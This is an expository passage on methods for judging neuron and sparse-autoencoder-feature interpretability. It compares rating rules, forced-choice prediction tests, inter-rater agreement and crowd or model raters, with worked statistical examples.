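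Next-token effects separated the models much better. Claude also tried to identify which tokens a feature promotes, a task on which random guessing would score 0.5. The median score was 0.74 for the trained model's features, 0.53 for its neurons and 0.5 for the shuffled model's features. A rule that includes effects on the output therefore tests whether the rest of the network uses the neuron or feature in a way that fits the theme in its examples, which the examples alone can't show.

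However, the control covers only the features that an autoencoder finds in a shuffled model, not that model's own neurons. Neither Elhage and colleagues nor Geva and colleagues had people rate neurons from an untrained network, so nobody knows what fraction would count as interpretable under either rule. It could be close to zero under the 80% rule and close to 100% under the lenient one, but this is a guess.

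Automated tests of larger models show why such a baseline matters. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) measured how well simple classifiers could detect concepts such as sentiment from the activations of neurons or features. In one layer of Gemma 2 2B, accuracy was 0.846 with sparse autoencoder features, 0.827 with neurons and 0.798 with a randomly initialized model. The corresponding figures for a layer of Llama 3.1 8B were 0.879, 0.876 and 0.837. Without the random models, one might have credited training with most of this accuracy.

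### One neuron under each rule

An invented neuron can illustrate the effect of the rule. A rater sees 20 snippets that activate it. Twelve are about weddings, five contain phone numbers, and three are unrelated to the rest and to each other.

| Rule | What counts | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Any pattern in at least 3 examples | weddings (12) and phone numbers (5) | interpretable, with two patterns covering 85% |
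| A given phrase describes most examples | "weddings" describes 60% | interpretable |
| One theme explains at least 80% | 16 needed, 12 found | not interpretable |
| 14-point rubric with a cut at 8 | depends on the rater's interpretation | either |

Whether a neuron passes the 80% single-theme rule depends partly on how broad a theme the rater will accept. Weddings and phone numbers have no obvious theme in common. But if the five phone-number snippets were about funerals instead, a rater who accepted "ceremonies" as a theme would count 17 of the 20 snippets, or 85%, and pass the neuron. A rater who treated weddings and funerals as separate themes would still fail it.

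Scoring the neuron with the rubric also requires its effects on the next token. Suppose that it promotes "bride" and "groom", but also several digits. Two raters who both choose "weddings" as the interpretation could score it quite differently, and a third might decide that such a mixture has no interpretation at all:

| Item | "Weddings", strict rater | "Weddings", generous rater | No interpretation |
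|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Highlighted tokens | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Promoted next tokens | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Separation of effects | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Specificity | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| **Total** | **7** | **11** | **0** |

A fourth rater could write "weddings or phone numbers". This fits 17 of the 20 snippets and all the promoted tokens, so the neuron might get 3 points for confidence, 4 for highlighted tokens and 3 for promoted tokens. Even with no points for specificity, it would score 10 and pass. The rubric has no item for whether the interpretation describes a single subject, so a high score doesn't guarantee that a neuron is monosemantic unless the rater rejects either/or interpretations.

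These differences can greatly change the fraction reported for a whole layer. Suppose a layer has 100 neurons, of which 30 have a theme that covers at least 16 of 20 examples, 40 are like the wedding neuron, and 30 have only themes that cover between three and ten examples. A study would correctly report 100% of them as interpretable under the lenient rule, 70% if a theme had to cover most examples, and 30% under the 80% rule.

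### Why 35% and a median of 0 are hard to compare

Elhage and colleagues' 35% and Bricken and colleagues' median of 0 don't necessarily conflict, so they aren't enough to show that the stricter 2023 rule removed most of the interpretable neurons from the count. A median of 0 means that at least half the neurons scored 0, but it doesn't show how the rest scored. If 35 neurons out of 100 score 12 and the other 65 score 0, the median is 0. The figure comparable to the 35% would be the share of neurons scoring above some cut, such as 8.

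The median is worse news than the 35% in one respect. A neuron with a clear theme, such as the wedding neuron, can still fail the 80% rule, whereas a score of 0 on the rubric means the rater could not form any hypothesis. If most of the neurons that failed in the SoLU study had themes that covered at least half of their examples, then the 2023 neurons were harder to interpret, or at least looked that way.

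The rating rule is only one possible reason for the difference between the studies. Elhage and colleagues rated neurons from models with one to 64 layers, and their ordinary models used GELU activations. Bricken and colleagues studied a single layer of 512 neurons with ReLU activations. If small networks have to fit more features into each neuron, their neurons will be more polysemantic under any rule. Depth alone is unlikely to explain the difference, because the SoLU study's ordinary one-layer model also had about 35% interpretable neurons.

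The training data probably differed too. Bricken and colleagues trained their model on the Pile, a public collection of text, instead of Anthropic's internal dataset, so that others could reproduce the work more easily. Anthropic's earlier models had presumably used the internal dataset.

The raters also saw different examples. The SoLU raters read whole paragraphs from the top of the activation range, while the 2023 study sampled the whole range and showed only four tokens on either side of the token in question. A theme such as "text about music" may be obvious from a paragraph but impossible to recognize from nine tokens. Many of the weaker examples must also have been hard to connect with any theme, because the average neuron had a nonzero activation on 46% of tokens in random text, and it is hard to think of a specific subject that comes up that often.

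Finally, the raters differed. Three of the SoLU paper's authors rated its neurons, while Jermyn, who was not an author of that paper, gave every human score in the 2023 study using his own standards. Even among the three SoLU raters, the fraction for ordinary models ranged from about 20% to about 40%.

Isolating the effect of the rule would require the same people to rate the same neurons from the same displays under both rules. The AlexNet judgments come close, since two counts are based on one set of answers, but they concern images and a different pair of rules.

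The same caution applies to the gap between neurons and sparse autoencoder features. The 2023 study found a large gap, with a median of 0 for neurons and 12 for features. But Ye and colleagues examined larger language models by hand and found conceptual meanings almost as easily among neurons as among autoencoder features. The two also scored similarly on their automated tests, with autoencoders slightly ahead on some measures and neurons on others. Their models all have more than one layer, unlike the model in the 2023 study, so both studies can be right about the networks they examined.

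## Tests that ask raters to predict a neuron's response

A forced-choice test has right answers, whereas a rater who calls a neuron interpretable is, under any rating rule, giving an opinion that nothing in the study can prove wrong. In the test, the participant first studies reference images, typically nine that activate a neuron strongly and nine that activate it least. The participant then sees two new photographs, one from each end of the neuron's activation range, and picks the one that activates the neuron more. Someone who guesses will be right half the time.

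### What a prediction measures that an opinion doesn't

The test catches patterns that raters merely imagine, like those Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators found in random sentences, because such patterns wouldn't help anyone choose correctly from a new pair. Participants also don't have to put what they see into words. A neuron that responds to an unnamed texture might fail most rating rules, but a participant who recognises the texture can still get every answer right.

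A high score on these tests doesn't show that a neuron is monosemantic. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat heads, car fronts and paws, so its reference images would probably include all three. A participant could match a new photograph of a car to the cars without seeing any connection between the cars and the cats.

Like a rating of top examples, the test is also poor at detecting interpretations that are too broad. A participant who thinks the neuron responds to all animals, when it responds only to pets, will answer incorrectly only if the second photograph shows a wild animal, and nothing in the usual design makes that likely.

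### Natural and synthetic reference images

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, gave people this test for neurons in InceptionV1. They wanted to measure how much feature visualizations help, and included photographs as reference images only as a baseline. In the first experiment, ten people familiar with convolutional networks judged 45 neurons, 36 of them chosen at random. In the second, 23 people judged 80 neurons, most of them new. Participants always chose between two photographs, and the strongly activating one ranked roughly 100th out of 50,000.

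| Reference images | Accuracy with photographs | Accuracy with synthetic images |
|---|---|---|
| Nine strongly and nine weakly activating, first experiment | 92% | 82% |
| Nine strongly and nine weakly activating, second experiment | 91% | 72% |
| One strongly activating, second experiment | 73% | 64% |

Without any reference images, participants in the first experiment scored close to 50%. The photographs helped more than the images synthesized to explain the neuron, which surprised the team. With photographs, participants also answered about 3.7 seconds faster and were more often confident when they were right.

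Accuracy rose from 73% to 91% with a larger display that showed more images and added weakly activating ones. Each change improved accuracy on its own. A few participants said they had sometimes identified the weakly activating photograph first and then chosen the other one.

The second experiment compared ten experts with 13 lay people, who were told only about the "favorite images" of a "computer program". It found no significant difference between the groups' scores (p = 0.44), but with groups this small, it could easily have missed a gap of a few points.

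People's opinions of the images and neurons were a poor guide to these results. At the start of the first experiment, participants rated how intuitive they found the synthetic images for three neurons, on a scale from −100 to 100. The ratings varied widely and were neutral on average, yet the same people then scored 82% with synthetic images. Participants also did only slightly better on nine neurons that the researchers had hand-picked because they looked interpretable than on random ones. Borowski and colleagues were often surprised that participants had found the right answer, and didn't know how they had done it. People may learn more from the images than they can explain, or they may be able to pass the test without understanding the neuron.

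### Covering part of the image

Photographs have an advantage in this test because participants are matching photographs to photographs. Feature visualizations are supposed to be better at separating what activates a neuron from what merely appears alongside it. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021). Participants saw two copies of the same strongly activating photograph, each with a square patch over a different part, and picked the copy that activated the neuron more. The team placed one patch where it lowered the activation most and the other where it lowered it least.

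Crowdworkers scored 67% with synthetic reference images, 67% with photographs and 60% with no reference images. Two of the authors also took the test and scored 1 to 6 points higher, depending on the condition. Either kind of reference image therefore added only about seven points for crowdworkers, and synthetic images had no advantage over photographs even on the task that should have suited them.

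People can beat 50% without reference images because covering the main object in a photograph usually affects a neuron's response more than covering the background. Always choosing the copy that hides less of the main object would have scored 63%. Accuracy also varied widely between neurons, with participants doing very well on a few but scoring at or just above chance on most.

### Nine models and no gain from scale

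Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, used the original test again to compare image models. Larger models have more neurons, so each neuron might be less likely to have several meanings. Models trained on more data also tend to make decisions more like people's, which could mean that they rely on features people recognise.

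The nine models included GoogLeNet (another name for InceptionV1), with 6.8 million parameters, and ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Two were CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions. These two had trained on 400 million examples instead of about one million. The team chose 84 neurons at random from each model, picking a layer first and then a neuron within it so that large layers wouldn't dominate.

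Crowdworkers on Mechanical Turk took the test. After passing practice trials, each answered 40 real questions mixed with five whose answers were obvious. Every neuron received 30 valid answers, each from a different person. Across all its experiments, the study collected more than 130,000 responses on 767 neurons from over 1,900 people. The results use only the 76,000 responses that passed quality checks, which excluded people who rushed, missed the obvious questions or took part twice.

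With photographs as reference images, raters were about 80% accurate for every model. They did no better on any other model than on GoogLeNet, the oldest, and somewhat worse on the newest designs (ConvNeXt and the vision transformers). Most differences between models were not statistically significant. The models' accuracy at classifying images ranged from about 60% to 85% but had no visible relationship with how well raters predicted their neurons' responses.

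Synthetic images helped raters less than photographs did in all seven models where the team tried them. The team left out the two vision transformers because it knew of no sound way to make synthetic images for them. Synthetic images worked significantly better for a version of ResNet-50 trained to resist tiny, misleading changes to its input than for any other model except GoogLeNet. Even for that version, photographs were much more helpful.

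The study rules out a large gain from scale, not a small one. In a pilot, accuracy varied across neurons with a standard deviation of about 15 points. If the main experiment was similar, the 95% margin on a difference between two models with 84 neurons each is

1.96 × √(2 × 0.15² / 84) = 0.045

or about 4.5 points. The team had planned the study to detect differences of 10 points, the smallest they considered relevant in practice.

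Neurons differed far more than models did. With a mean of 80% and a standard deviation of 15 points, a model could easily have one neuron at 65% and another at 95%. Some of this variation is noise, since 30 answers per neuron give a standard error of about 7 points when true accuracy is 80%, but noise alone would not produce a standard deviation of 15 points.

The team couldn't find out what makes a neuron's response easy to predict. Neurons that activate rarely, or in one small part of the image, were no easier than others. In the two CLIP models, neurons in later layers were clearly easier, but most of the other models showed no substantial trend.

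### Harder questions

The 80% accuracy was for the easiest possible questions. The team repeated the test on ResNet-50 and its CLIP version with less extreme photographs but the same reference images. Accuracy fell sharply at the first step down in activation, and almost to chance with synthetic reference images, even though the strongly activating photograph still activated the neuron more strongly than 99% of the images in the dataset did.

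The new photographs might activate a neuron for a different reason than the reference images do. The team checked 15 neurons in GoogLeNet and found that their activations formed a single smooth peak, not separate clusters, and took this as evidence that the harder questions were fair. But a single peak can still contain several kinds of input, and a neuron's meaning can change gradually along its activation range. The two photographs in the harder questions are also closer together in activation, so accuracy would probably drop somewhat even for a monosemantic neuron. Still, the drop shows that people who can predict a neuron's response to its strongest inputs often can't predict its response to slightly weaker ones.

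The drop also varied between neurons. The neurons people found easiest in the original test didn't necessarily stay easy, so a list of interpretable neurons would depend on how hard the questions were.

### From mean accuracy to a share of neurons

A mean accuracy of 80% doesn't mean that 80% of neurons are interpretable. If participants understand a share f of the neurons perfectly and guess on the rest, mean accuracy is

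f + (1 − f)/2

which is 80% when f = 60%. Other mixtures give the same mean, as four invented networks with 100 neurons each show:

| True accuracy on each neuron | Mean | Standard deviation | Neurons above 67% | Neurons at 90% or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% on all 100 | 80% | 0 points | 100 | 0 |
| 100% on 60, 50% on 40 | 80% | 24 points | 60 | 60 |
| 95% on 50, 65% on 50 | 80% | 15 points | 50 | 50 |
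| 87.5% on 80, 50% on 20 | 80% | 15 points | 80 | 0 |

The last two networks have the same mean, and both have the same spread as the pilot, but very different numbers of their neurons pass each cut-off. Calculating the fraction of interpretable neurons from test results therefore requires every neuron's score and a cut-off.

The lowest sensible cut-off is a score that people rarely reach by guessing. Someone who guesses 30 times gets at least 20 right about 5% of the time, so a cut-off of 20 out of 30 (67%) selects neurons on which people probably do better than chance, which is a low standard for calling a neuron "interpretable".

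A cut-off of 90% is closer to Elhage and colleagues' 80% rule. If a participant recognises the pattern in 80% of trials and guesses on the other 20%, getting half of those right, the expected accuracy is 90%. In a test with 30 answers, the cut-off is 27 correct. A participant whose true accuracy on a neuron is exactly 90% reaches 27 only about 65% of the time, so a study using this cut-off would need more answers per neuron to classify borderline cases reliably.

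Zimmermann and colleagues released their raters' responses, so anyone can apply either cut-off to them. Other researchers have mostly used the data to check automated measures, such as the one based on image similarity in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*. The 2023 team estimated that having people test every neuron in GoogLeNet would cost about $25,000.

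### How people score without knowing what activates the neuron

Participants can sometimes answer by elimination. If the weakly activating reference images are full of corn and one of the two new photographs also shows corn, participants can correctly choose the other photograph without knowing what the neuron responds to.

*Capability ≠ Interpretability*, a 2026 preprint by Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, measured how much this helps. They repeated the test for two of the nine models, keeping the weakly activating reference images but replacing the strongly activating ones with images from the middle of the ranking, around number 25,000 of 50,000. These middle images reveal almost nothing about what activates the neuron. If the test measured only understanding of what activates a neuron, participants would have scored 50%.

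| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B32 |
|---|---|---|
| Original test | 83% | 80% |
| Uninformative reference images | 60% | 53% |
| Difference | 23 points | 27 points |
| Difference as a share of the room above the baseline | 23/40 = 57.5% | 27/47 = 57.4% |

Colin and colleagues subtract the baseline and conclude that the ranking reverses, with ViT-B32 the more interpretable model. But subtraction puts ResNet-50 at a disadvantage, because a perfect score would be only 40 points above its baseline, compared with 47 for ViT-B32. Dividing each model's gain over its baseline by the largest possible gain gives about 57% for both models, though the preprint doesn't make this calculation.

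Division is the right correction if participants understand the neuron in a share k of trials and otherwise fall back on elimination, which succeeds at the baseline rate b. Accuracy is then

k + (1 − k)b

and solving for k gives (accuracy − b)/(1 − b). In practice, people may combine the two kinds of evidence, so this is only an approximation. Subtraction answers a different question, namely how many points the strongly activating images add.

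Neither ranking has much support, because the original gap of three points is smaller than the 4.5-point margin for comparing two models, and the control adds its own sampling error. The control may also underestimate how well elimination works, because participants who believe that the middle-ranked images show what a neuron responds to may look for similar images and choose wrongly.

More importantly, the baseline isn't 50% and differs between models, which also affects any cut-off. If elimination alone gives 60% accuracy on a neuron, participants will reach 20 out of 30 about 29% of the time, not 5%. For ResNet-50, the cut-off would have to rise to 23 out of 30 (77%) to bring that rate back to about 5%.

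Knowing what a neuron doesn't respond to is a kind of understanding, but often not a very useful one. Borowski and colleagues ranked images by a neuron's value before InceptionV1's activation function, which sets negative values to zero. The weakly activating images may share a clear theme, but the neuron passes mostly zeros to later layers for those images and for many others.

### Clicking on a feature and naming it

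Colin and colleagues replaced the forced choice with two tasks that offer no wrong option to eliminate. They used these tasks to test sparse autoencoder features from the final layers of six vision transformers, not neurons, so the results don't measure how interpretable those models' neurons are.

Participants saw a synthetic image of the feature, nine photographs that activate it strongly, and heatmaps showing where it is active in each photograph. In the location task, they clicked on the part of a new photograph where they expected the feature to be active. In the naming task, they wrote a short description and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

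The score for a click depends on the new photograph's heatmap. If p is the share of pixels with values no higher than the one clicked, and m is the same share for the heatmap's average value, the score is

s = 0.5 × p/m, if p is less than m

s = 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − m)/(1 − m), otherwise

Under the formula, the average score of a random click depends on m, although the preprint states that it is 0.5 for any feature, which would put all models on the same scale. A random click is equally likely to land at any p. It averages 0.25 when it falls below m and 0.75 when it falls above, so its overall average is 0.75 − 0.5m, which equals 0.5 only if m = 0.5. When a feature is active in one small region, most pixels are below the average, and with m = 0.8 a random click averages 0.35.

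The chance level therefore still varies between features, which puts those with small active regions at a disadvantage. Models with more of these features still scored higher (a rank correlation of 0.91 across the six models), so the flaw doesn't explain that result. People also don't click at random, and someone who always clicks on the main object may do well without understanding the feature, as in the occlusion test. Repeating the task with uninformative examples would measure how well people can do without that understanding.

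For the naming task, a CLIP model compared each description with crops of the nine photographs that activated the feature most strongly. Each crop was centred on the spot where the feature was most active. Descriptions paired with the wrong feature scored 0.19 on average. Like a rating of top examples, this score mostly measures recall rather than precision.

| Model | Location score (out of 100) | Naming score | Confidence (1 to 5) |
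|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (supervised) | 80.3 | 0.274 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B (supervised) | 86 | 0.273 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71 | 0.259 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 80 | 0.260 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 3.38 |

The two supervised models learned from labelled images. The other four are foundation models, trained without such labels for use in many tasks. Colin and colleagues conclude that foundation models are consistently less interpretable, and the naming scores are consistent with this. On location, though, DINOv3 and CLIP score within a point of ViT-S, which is almost six points behind ViT-B. Six models are also very few for a general claim about types of training.

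The location scores are medians over features and, like mean accuracy, they don't give the share of features that are interpretable. The team tested many features with few answers each because their pilot showed that this gives a more stable score for a whole model. Counting interpretable features requires many answers per feature, so that each one can be placed above or below a cut-off.

### Confidence and accuracy

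Participants were most confident about DINOv2's features, but those features had the lowest location score and the second-lowest naming score. Across the six models, the rank correlation between confidence and location score is about zero, but it would be 0.7 without DINOv2. Confidence varied little between models, from 3.38 to 3.68, so small differences determine their ranking by confidence.

In the 2023 forced-choice test, confident answers were more often correct for almost all models when the reference images were photographs, but for at most two models when the images were synthetic. Raters' feeling of having understood a neuron can therefore be a reasonable guide when they see photographs but nearly worthless when they see synthetic images. This matters for rating studies because they mostly record that feeling, and Bricken and colleagues' rubric awards points for it.

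## Who the raters are and how well they agree

Three of the SoLU paper's authors, Nelson Elhage, Tristan Hume and Dario Amodei, did its blind ratings, and one of them applied a stricter standard than the others. SoLU raised the fraction of neurons rated interpretable from about 20% to 60% in the stricter rater's judgment, and from about 40% to 60% in the others'.

Elhage and colleagues gave two reasons for the difference, a higher bar and less tolerance for small activations. The second is the better explanation, because a higher bar in general should have lowered the SoLU fraction as well. SoLU neurons probably had fewer of the small, unrelated activations that bothered this annotator.

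Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between one annotator and the other two combined. If the three split the neurons evenly, each judged about 100 of the 300 from ordinary models. The 95% margin of error on the difference would then be about 10 points, half the observed gap.

Elhage and colleagues don't say whether any two annotators rated the same neuron, so readers can't calculate how often the annotators agreed about a particular neuron. The overall figure of 35% doesn't settle this, because the annotators' individual figures of 20%, 40% and 40% average to a similar 33% whether each neuron received one rating or three.

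### Agreement beyond chance

Two raters who both fail most neurons will agree often even if they judge at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of neurons on which the raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each rater passed as many neurons as they actually did but chose them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

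Suppose that one rater passes 12 of 60 neurons and another passes 24, including those 12. They agree on the 12 that both pass and the 36 that both fail, or 80% of the total. Chance would give 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 56%, so

κ = (0.80 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56) ≈ 0.55

The two raters rank the neurons consistently. The strict one passes 20% of them, and the lenient one passes those same neurons plus another 20%, so they differ only in where they draw the line. Their kappa of about 0.55 looks mediocre, but it is the highest possible for two raters with these pass rates.

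With the same pass rates, the raters could also agree much less:

| Neurons both pass | Neurons both fail | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 36 | 80% | 0.55 |
| 8 | 32 | 67% | 0.24 |
| 5 | 29 | 57% | 0.02 |
| 0 | 24 | 40% | −0.36 |

The SoLU annotators rated about 20% and 40% of the baseline neurons as interpretable. Even if every annotator had rated every neuron, these percentages would fit any row of this table. Which row is right matters because raters with different thresholds will report different fractions but can still agree on which neurons are clearest. If they disagree on that, it is doubtful that their fractions measure a property of the neurons.

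Kappa also depends on how often raters find something. Bolukbasi and colleagues' two annotators judged the same sets of sentences, so one can estimate kappa from the published percentages. The table assumes that both annotators found patterns equally often:

| Source of the ten sentences | Agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single BERT neurons (25 sets) | 92% | 73% | 0.70 |
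| Random directions (33 sets) | 82% | 83% | −0.10 |
| Random sentences (29 sets) | 62% | 56% | 0.14 |

If one annotator was responsible for all the unmatched patterns, the last two kappas rise to 0 and 0.26, and the first hardly changes.

The annotators found patterns in nearly every set from random directions, so there were too few failures to show whether they could agree on when a pattern was missing. The negative kappa for these directions therefore doesn't mean that they were careless.

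The low kappa for random sentences is more informative because it suggests that raters imagine patterns in different sets, so requiring two raters to agree is a good way to filter out imagined patterns. On average, a single rater found a pattern in 33% of the random sets and 84% of the neuron sets, while both raters found one in 14% and 80%. The samples are small, but adding a second rater appears to remove more than half of the false positives while losing few of the patterns found in the neuron sets.

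### Correcting a fraction for rater error

If a study knew how often its raters were wrong, it could correct the fraction it reports. Sensitivity is the share of interpretable neurons that raters pass, and specificity is the share of uninterpretable neurons that they fail. Then

true fraction = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This is the earlier formula for the reported fraction, solved for the true one. With an assumed sensitivity of 0.80 and specificity of 0.85, an observed 35% becomes

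(0.35 + 0.85 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.85 − 1) = 0.20 / 0.65 ≈ 31%

and an observed 60% becomes 69%. The SoLU gap grows from 25 points to 38, because rater errors of this size shrink every difference between models to 65% of its true value. The correction magnifies sampling error by the same factor, so a margin of 12 points on one group of 60 neurons becomes 18. It therefore can't turn an uncertain difference into a certain one.

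The result depends heavily on the assumed specificity. If it is 0.70 instead of 0.85, the observed 35% corresponds to a true fraction of 10%. If it is 0.65, the true fraction is zero, because raters would wrongly pass 35% of neurons even if none were interpretable. Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators found patterns in random sentences about 35% of the time, although they used a much more lenient rule than the SoLU raters did.

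The formula could also explain the disagreement among the SoLU annotators. If the strict annotator was always right, 20% of baseline neurons and 60% of SoLU neurons are interpretable. Raters with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.70 would then report 40% and 60%, which is what the other two annotators found. The true gain from SoLU would be 40 points, and the two lenient annotators would have found only half of it.

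If the lenient annotators were right instead, constant error rates can't explain the strict annotator's figures, because such errors shrink the gap between the models and the strict annotator found a larger gap. This annotator would have had to reject half of the interpretable baseline neurons and almost none of the interpretable SoLU neurons. That could happen if the annotator counted weak, unrelated activations against a neuron, since SoLU neurons have fewer of them. Whether such activations should count depends on what "interpretable" means. The formula assumes that the raters share one definition, but these three may not have.

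Nobody has measured sensitivity and specificity for the SoLU raters. Mixing in random snippets would show how often raters accept patterns that arise by chance, and mixing in neurons that earlier work had explained in detail would show how often they miss a real pattern. Both tests would be imperfect, because well-understood neurons are probably easier to interpret than average and random snippets don't reproduce the half-coherent examples of a polysemantic neuron.

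### Researchers as raters

Researchers often rate neurons in their own networks. They know what to look for, such as a neuron that fires on part of a word and promotes the next part, which someone unfamiliar with tokens might dismiss as noise. But colleagues who have read the same papers may share expectations, so they can agree with each other while making the same mistake.

Many studies aren't designed to detect disagreement between raters. Adam Jermyn gave every score on Bricken and colleagues' 14-point rubric, so there were no other scores to compare with his. For *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, two authors collectively inspected 30 features per autoencoder. They warned that the method relies heavily on subjective judgment and that raters might miss more abstract features.

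*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* gave each rater equal numbers of features from both training methods to account for differences in strictness. A strict rater therefore lowers both methods' scores by about the same amount. This balancing doesn't help when a rater is strict about something that only one method produces, as may have happened with small activations in the SoLU study.

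Rater errors can also hide a real difference. In *Jumping Ahead* (2024), five blinded raters found features from three kinds of sparse autoencoder similarly interpretable. That may well be correct, but with the error rates assumed above, a true difference of 10 points would appear as 6.5, which a small study could easily miss.

The raters in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, whom the paper calls crowdworkers, were also experts. They came from the Slack channel of ARENA, whose members are machine learning researchers interested in AI alignment and safety. For each neuron or sparse autoencoder feature from Pythia-70M, a small language model, they saw the tokens that most strongly activated it, the predictions that changed most when the team removed it, and shaded examples of text. They then rated its interpretability from 0 to 100.

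| How the team chose them | Neurons, average rating | Sparse autoencoder features, average rating |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 32.6 | 52.8 |
| The 30 with the largest effect on subject-verb agreement | 30.2 | 62.3 |
| The 30 with the largest effect on identifying professions from biographies | 36.0 | 81.5 |

The features scored higher in every row. Features that mattered most for a task were easier to interpret than random ones, while neurons that mattered for a task were about as hard to interpret as other neurons.

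The paper uses "neuron" for any coordinate of the model's activations, including those that haven't passed through an activation function. We have much less reason to expect the latter to be meaningful on their own, so the gap between MLP neurons and features may be smaller than the 20 points reported between random neurons and random features. The paper gives no figure for agreement between raters.

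The team noticed that many raters tended to label features by topic, such as "text about politics", and to overlook grammar, such as plural nouns. This may have lowered the ratings for features involved in subject-verb agreement, and could explain part of the difference between 62.3 and 81.5. A high kappa would not have ruled out this problem, because raters who all overlook grammar will agree with each other.

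The team expected a random sample of people to vary more in their ratings. More variation would lower kappa, but a more varied group might be less likely to make the same mistake.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) note in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* that few studies have had human raters compare neurons and features directly.

### Crowdworkers

Crowdworkers have little training and usually work fast. For *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022), workers on Mechanical Turk wrote one sentence about what the highlighted regions had in common across the images that most activated a neuron. They had up to an hour, but in early trials they took about 30 seconds. To qualify, they had to choose the most descriptive caption for each of two neurons.

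Three workers described each neuron, and the team compared their descriptions using BERTScore, an automated measure of how similar two texts are in meaning. This doesn't measure whether the workers agree that a neuron is interpretable. Two workers might write "dogs" and "animals" and both consider the neuron interpretable, even though their descriptions differ. If both wrote "various objects", they would get a perfect score although neither had found a pattern.

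The best measurements of crowdworkers' errors come from *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026), which used a simpler task. Workers saw a description of a neuron and 15 images, and selected the images that contained the described concept. They had each completed more than 10,000 approved tasks, with an approval rate above 98%. Each task took about 15 seconds, or one second per image.

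In a trial on ten neurons of the image classifier ResNet-50, nine workers judged each image, and the team compared their answers with ImageNet's labels. About 23% of the answers differed from the labels. An earlier version of the study, which used five neurons with clear concepts, put the error rate at 13%. ImageNet's labels also contain mistakes, so some of the 23% may have been correct answers.

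This revision greatly affects the results for rare concepts. If a concept is found in 1% of images and all three answers are yes, it lowers the estimated chance that the concept is really present from 75% to 27%.

The team's Bayesian method takes this into account. If η is the error rate and raters make mistakes independently, each yes multiplies the odds that the concept is present by (1 − η)/η, and each no divides them by the same amount:

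odds after rating = odds before × ((1 − η)/η)^(yes answers − no answers)

With η = 0.23, the multiplier is about 3.3. The team assumed that a concept is present in 5% of images before anyone answers, which gives starting odds of 1 to 19. Three answers then lead to the following probabilities:

| Yes answers out of three | Majority vote | Probability that the concept is present |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | present | 66% |
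| 2 | present | 15% |
| 1 | absent | 2% |
| 0 | absent | 0.1% |

A majority vote treats two yes answers the same as three, although the concept is probably absent when only two raters say yes. The team's preferred version replaces the fixed 5% with an estimate for each image from SigLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text, so the result is no longer purely a human judgment.

Each answer cost $0.004. In the main study, three workers judged each of 180 images for every pairing of a neuron with a description, so each pairing cost $2.16 and all 1,000 cost $2,160. The team estimated that reaching the same accuracy with uniform sampling and majority voting would have cost about $90,000. A small budget is better spent on more images with fewer raters each, while a larger budget justifies more raters per image.

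Agreement among the workers was low. Fleiss's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance among more than two raters, was 0.40 in the trial. In the main study it was 0.27 for ResNet-50 neurons and 0.19 for vision transformer neurons. When three of the authors rated 150 images for each of the ten trial neurons, their kappa was 0.77, so the images were clear enough for careful raters to agree on most of them. Bad descriptions caused some of the disagreement in the main study. For example, one automated method sometimes returned "Undetermined Selectivity", which doesn't name anything a rater could look for in an image.

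The way the team combined the ratings changed the scores but not the winner. These are the average correlations between a neuron's activation and the concept's presence, for the description method that came first:

| How the team combined the ratings | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Bayesian, human answers only | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Bayesian, with SigLIP's estimates | 0.18 | 0.25 |

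The same method came first in every case, although its score for the vision transformer more than doubled from the second row to the third. If the same pattern holds for fractions of interpretable neurons, crowd ratings will be better for telling which of two networks has the larger fraction than for estimating either fraction.

Oikarinen and colleagues also warn that crowdworkers may favour simple descriptions over complex ones that need specialist knowledge. For example, fewer people can check an image for a particular breed of dog than for "dog". In a study that asks workers to judge neurons directly, this would lead them to judge some interpretable neurons with specialised subjects as uninterpretable. The bias would be worse for a network with more such neurons, and adding workers wouldn't remove it.

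Expertise probably matters more for some tasks than for others. In Borowski and colleagues' forced-choice test, experts and lay people had similar accuracy. That test only requires matching images by eye, whereas a rater of language model neurons may need to recognise a programming language or a quirk of tokenization.

### Language models as raters

Language models can rate far more neurons than people can, but researchers have to check whether the two reach similar judgments. In *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) compared them directly by giving both the same task. A rater sees five short texts, four of which activate a sparse autoencoder feature, and has to pick out the one that doesn't. Nobody has to write a description of the feature, and random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

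The two authors did the human ratings themselves, on 105 features from SmolLM2 135M, a small language model. Their accuracy averaged 64% overall and 78% when the activating texts came from the top tenth of the feature's activation range. Their accuracy was above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven.

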